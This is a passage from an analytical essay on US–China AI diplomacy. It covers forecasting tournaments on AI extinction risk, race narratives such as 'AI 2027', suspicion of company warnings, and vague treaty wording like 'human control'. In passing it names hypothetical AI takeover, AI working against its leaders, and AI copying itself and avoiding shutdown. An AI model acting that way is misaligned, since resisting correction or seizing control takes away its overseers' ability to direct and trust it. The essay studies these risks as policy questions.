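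Each government has also suspected that warnings about AI help the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, and the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. Both governments later softened their language. The Chinese suspicion had some basis. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he argued that it would require cooperation with China, but he also said that China must not become the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to accept second place. Asia Times (2026) found that some commentators in China thought Washington wanted to talk only because it feared losing its lead.

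How much China would give up by slowing down depends on how far behind it is, and the two sides describe the gap differently. Huxiu cites a Stanford comparison in which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, meaning people would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Both may be right, and a country with nearly equal models but much worse chips would lose little from a limit on today's models and a great deal from a freeze on its computing power.

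Chinese scholars who favour cooperation with the United States tend to ask for something other than a slowdown. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes one at Tsinghua who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and wants the two countries to work on narrow, clearly shared risks, such as attacks by terrorists or criminals who gain new abilities from AI. By that standard, the common pace that Amodei proposes is out of reach for now, because the two governments would have to agree on how fast their leading companies may advance. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly thinks that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a competitive tool to take aggressive action together.

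The Tsinghua scholar also worries that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her proposals include exercises in which officials from both countries work through imagined incidents. The exercises could show which events each government would report, and neither would have to give up a model or a chip to take part.

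## How a common account can harden disagreement

Exercises of that kind work best if officials who study the same incident come to see it similarly, but they may not. People can examine the same account of AI danger for months, understand one another's reasons, and disagree almost as much at the end. Rivals can also turn against each other if an account presents one of them as the threat, and they can stop trusting it if its authors profit from it. Sometimes rivals accept the same text only because each reads it differently.

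### Debate that changes few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events over the next year or two. From June to October they estimated the chances of various disasters, read one another's reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few of them changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

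Some participants later blamed the format, in which they argued through written comment threads. One often waited more than a week for a reply, and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The institute then tried a more intensive method, described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

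The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives these median estimates:

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
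| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate may have contributed little even to the worried group's small shift, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the best questions due to be resolved by 2030 would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

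The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer run: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that people disagree about AI risk mostly over causes and forecasts, and much less over morals.

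When two groups start this far apart, even strong evidence that both interpret in the same way can widen the gap. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who began at 0.12% should move to 1.2%, and someone who began at 20% should move to 71%. Both have updated correctly, but they are now about 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. In the two-lab example, a lab has reason to hold back only if it puts the danger from a lone racer above 20%, so the sceptic would need three independent results of this strength to have reason to hold back.

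The study involved only 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants. The result therefore applies more to committed opponents than to a minister who has no settled view.

Events seem to have changed people's views more than debate did. The institute also regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among those who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so the difference between the groups fell by about half.

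The superforecasters had good reason to revise their views. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. Across four such tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) that accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so neither group can use its record so far to settle the argument about 2100.

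The groups now largely agree on less extreme harms. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked both groups for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Rivals might do better to plan together for an event of this size than for extinction.

The best argument for the debates is that they showed where the two groups disagreed. One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but the sceptics expected to change their views if someone demonstrated such abilities. People who will never agree about what will happen by 2100 could still make commitments that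 depend on the result of such a test.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a danger will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Two advisers may both put a risk at 10%, one after studying many trials and the other with no trials to study. Only the second is likely to change that estimate much when a good new trial appears.

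Resolving a crux may reassure one group without changing the other's view, because the two groups can care about different questions. The worried group's most important questions tended to concern research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Both groups considered it very informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds, so a few respected sceptics who changed theirs could have more influence than another joint report.

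### When the rival is the danger

If the actor in a threat model is a rival country, the obvious remedy is to get ahead of it, so people who accept the account may race harder. Suppose the players in the two-lab example are countries, and one comes to believe that losing to the other would be 5 points worse than it had thought. If it holds back while its rival races, it now expects −8 instead of −3. Its estimate of the chance of disaster hasn't changed, but it must be 86% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, compared with 50% before.

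In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of an actual one, including weaker safety precautions and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

The best-known account to take the opposite approach is "Situational Awareness" (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He considered AI a decisive strategic technology, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. He also took loss of control seriously, and argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work. He is partly right, because a leader with a rival close behind has less time to be careful. But China would have to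 accept a permanent disadvantage for the sake of American caution. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same assumptions to argue against racing, since a technology powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance could also start a war or escape its makers' control.

The reception of "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how a warning about racing can become an argument for it. In the scenario, American leaders learn that their AI may be working against them but fear that they will lose to China if they stop. In one ending they race on and AI takes over, and in the other they slow down and AI is enormously beneficial. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked in the same interview whether the government could pause AI if it were getting out of control, he said he did not know. He worried that China might continue and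 that Americans would, as Lawfare quotes him, ["find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."]() Other readers rejected the account, and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it speculative science fiction.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the race with China is partly imaginary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage describing the story of a US–China race for global dominance as largely "a fiction" and the real race as one between mostly American companies. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence soon and that the government wanted AI mainly for economic development. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon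 Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

The Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. In its 2025 comments on the American AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

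*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar case about governments, arguing that officials and companies use the race to resist regulation at home and to reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. The race story also affects people in the rival country. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

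The belief that China is racing to superintelligence could eventually lead it to do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem bent on such a race, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. They see three dangers in a race: the other side may win, fear of falling behind may cause a war, and everyone may lose control of the technology. An account that includes only the first danger makes moving fast look safe.

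A rival can be a real part of the danger. A model without safeguards, whether Chinese or American, can help someone attack a hospital in the other country, and no government would believe an account that left this out. Chinese companies may be competing even without a government crash programme, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. The two governments began talks in 2026 even though American officials were still describing AI development as a race.

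The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that it is incoherent for Anthropic to support international pacing, which would need China's cooperation, while wanting to deny China advanced chips. The two positions can be consistent, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each tried to stay ahead. But holding both makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe that the purpose is safety. Rivals could reduce this problem by defining threats by conduct that either side might be guilty of, such as releasing a model without filters against biological misuse, without naming countries.

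### When the authors stand to gain

The companies that warn most loudly about AI also sell it, and the rules they prefer could benefit them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made this objection in August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he asked whether superintelligence would be restricted to a few institutions or available to everyone. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes him as finding it "inherently problematic" that an extreme concentration of power should be the only safe path. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September, after Dario Amodei called for a common slowdown, Zuckerberg said safety was up to each company. He expected competition and market forces to make models safe.

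Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In July he published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Pakistan's foreign minister raised related worries about concentrated control and denial of technology at the UN Security Council.

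Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic want. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $40 million spends half. The same requirement may therefore force the smaller company out of the market, whether or not anyone intended that.

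The timing of the warnings has added to the suspicion. Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown in June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes how warnings could make both companies look cautious to voters and investors. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

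OpenAI's answer is stronger because a company gives up more by pausing than by making a statement. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. Suppose also that a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. Hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If the company would pause training half the time when the danger was serious but only 5% of the time otherwise, seeing a pause should raise the estimate from 20% to 71%. A two-week pause on some models is weaker evidence than that, but a company hoping for publicity could have sought it with less disruption to its work.

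The critics have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development speeds up, Hugging Face distributes open models, and Meta would have to follow standards that its competitors had helped write. These interests don't make the critics wrong about concentration of power, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't make it wrong about AI building AI. The superforecasters have no AI models to sell, and most expect a major AI-driven harm by 2050. Their agreement is more useful to a suspicious government than another company's signature, although it doesn't cover extinction or any particular remedy.

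Suspicion can block an agreement even when nobody refutes the threat model behind it. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the White House had drafted an order to create an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, which made the eventual standards look even more like the work of the companies that would benefit.

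### Present harms and catastrophes

Researchers who study the harm AI already does have made a similar complaint for years. In March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the real dangers came from the people and companies using AI now, through exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described public warnings about AI as battles among deeply divided factions, some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes, and some about revenue.

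The dispute is partly about which dangers get attention. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments convene task forces on hypothetical systems while laws on labour and surveillance fall behind. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military AI systems that people already use to kill.

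*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants on whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The researchers showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle Noema's complaint, because legislatures have limited time and ministries have limited budgets, and these are harder to expand than the range of things a person worries about.

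The two camps can still want the same measures. Rules that make companies report incidents, let outsiders examine their models and hold them liable for damage would help with both a biased hiring system and an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. But researchers who study present harms have little reason to support a shared threat model that covers only catastrophes, even though they may know best how AI systems fail in ordinary use.

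### Words that postpone the argument

Rivals can avoid all these disputes for a while by choosing words that each can read in its own way. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, explains how this can work, using the example of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. The museum's director, its patron and the trappers who supplied animals cooperated for years with different aims. The director wanted evidence about evolution, the patron wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers wanted to be paid.

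They could do so because they used the same specimens, maps and forms. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. For example, amateur collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but divided the state into ecological zones.

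"Human control" can mean different things to different parties in AI diplomacy. At the Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister and Xi Jinping used similar language that week. A scientist may mean that developers can prove a system will not resist correction, which nobody yet knows how to do. A government may mean that an officer signs the order, or that the state controls the companies. They could all sign a statement containing the phrase and understand their obligations differently.

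Problems arise when somebody has to act on a shared account. On 2 June 2026 an American executive order asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the section making this request authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to impose export controls that froze Anthropic's most powerful models. The Internet Governance Project reports that critics argued the review was voluntary in name only. Companies had learned that they could not tell from the review's voluntary status what would happen if officials became alarmed.

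The planned standards body for frontier AI has a similar problem, because its founders have not settled what counts as a frontier model. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models do not expect to be in the first round of assessments but could fall under the rules later. That may keep them from opposing the body now but lead to a larger dispute when it publishes its criteria. Washington and Beijing face much the same difficulty with the undefined term "super intelligence".

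A dispute over what an agreement means can do more harm if it surfaces late. Suppose two labs promise to hold back any model that gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon. One takes this to mean that at least 5 more novices in 100 succeed at a test task, and the other takes it to mean at least 20. While models help only 3 more, both labs can release them and the agreement seems to work. When each lab then builds a model that helps 12 more, the first holds its model back and watches the second release its own. The second has kept its promise as it understood it, but the first will probably conclude that the second cheated. The labs now trust each other less than if they had never made the agreement, and the cautious one has already lost customers.

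There is still a good case for vagueness, because without it there may be no first agreement at all. In November 1967, after that year's Arab–Israeli war, the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories", so Israel could read it as some of the land and Arab governments as all of it. The resolution became a starting point for later peace talks, though governments still dispute what it requires. Similarly, the Bletchley Declaration did not define catastrophic harm, but governments at the same summit commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*, which gave experts from rival countries a reason to keep working together.

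Rivals might limit the harm by following the museum's example. Its trappers did not have to accept the director's ideas about evolution, but he gave them exact instructions for recording where and when they caught each animal. The people involved could disagree about the purpose of the work because they were precise about what they exchanged. For AI, two governments could leave "human control" undefined in a leaders' statement while their officials agreed on a form for reporting incidents, with the time, the systems affected and the model's version. The governments could then disagree about what an incident meant while looking at the same facts.

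### Conditions that make disagreement worse

Debate helps least when the evidence won't arrive for decades and people have to rely on their general picture of how the world changes. This is more true of loss of control than of biological weapons, where a new laboratory trial can change estimates of the risk within a year. Demonstrations could narrow the disagreement, but only if both sides have said beforehand which results would count as evidence.

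Naming a rival does the most damage when each side knows little about the other's plans and believes that the loser could never catch up. A government that thinks a loss would be permanent will treat almost any uncertainty about its rival's intentions as a reason to go faster, while one that expects only a temporary disadvantage could recover from misjudging them.

Readers are most suspicious of the authors when the same companies hold the evidence, propose the remedy and would be hurt less by it than their competitors. A limit on the pace of AI development, based on confidential data from the leading labs, would meet all these conditions unless outsiders could check the data and help set the limit.

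Vague wording is fairly harmless until a decision depends on it. It becomes dangerous when the decision is urgent, one side has already made a concession, and no one has the authority to interpret the text. For example, if an AI system shut down a power grid, vague wording could cause the incident channel between Washington and Beijing to fail.
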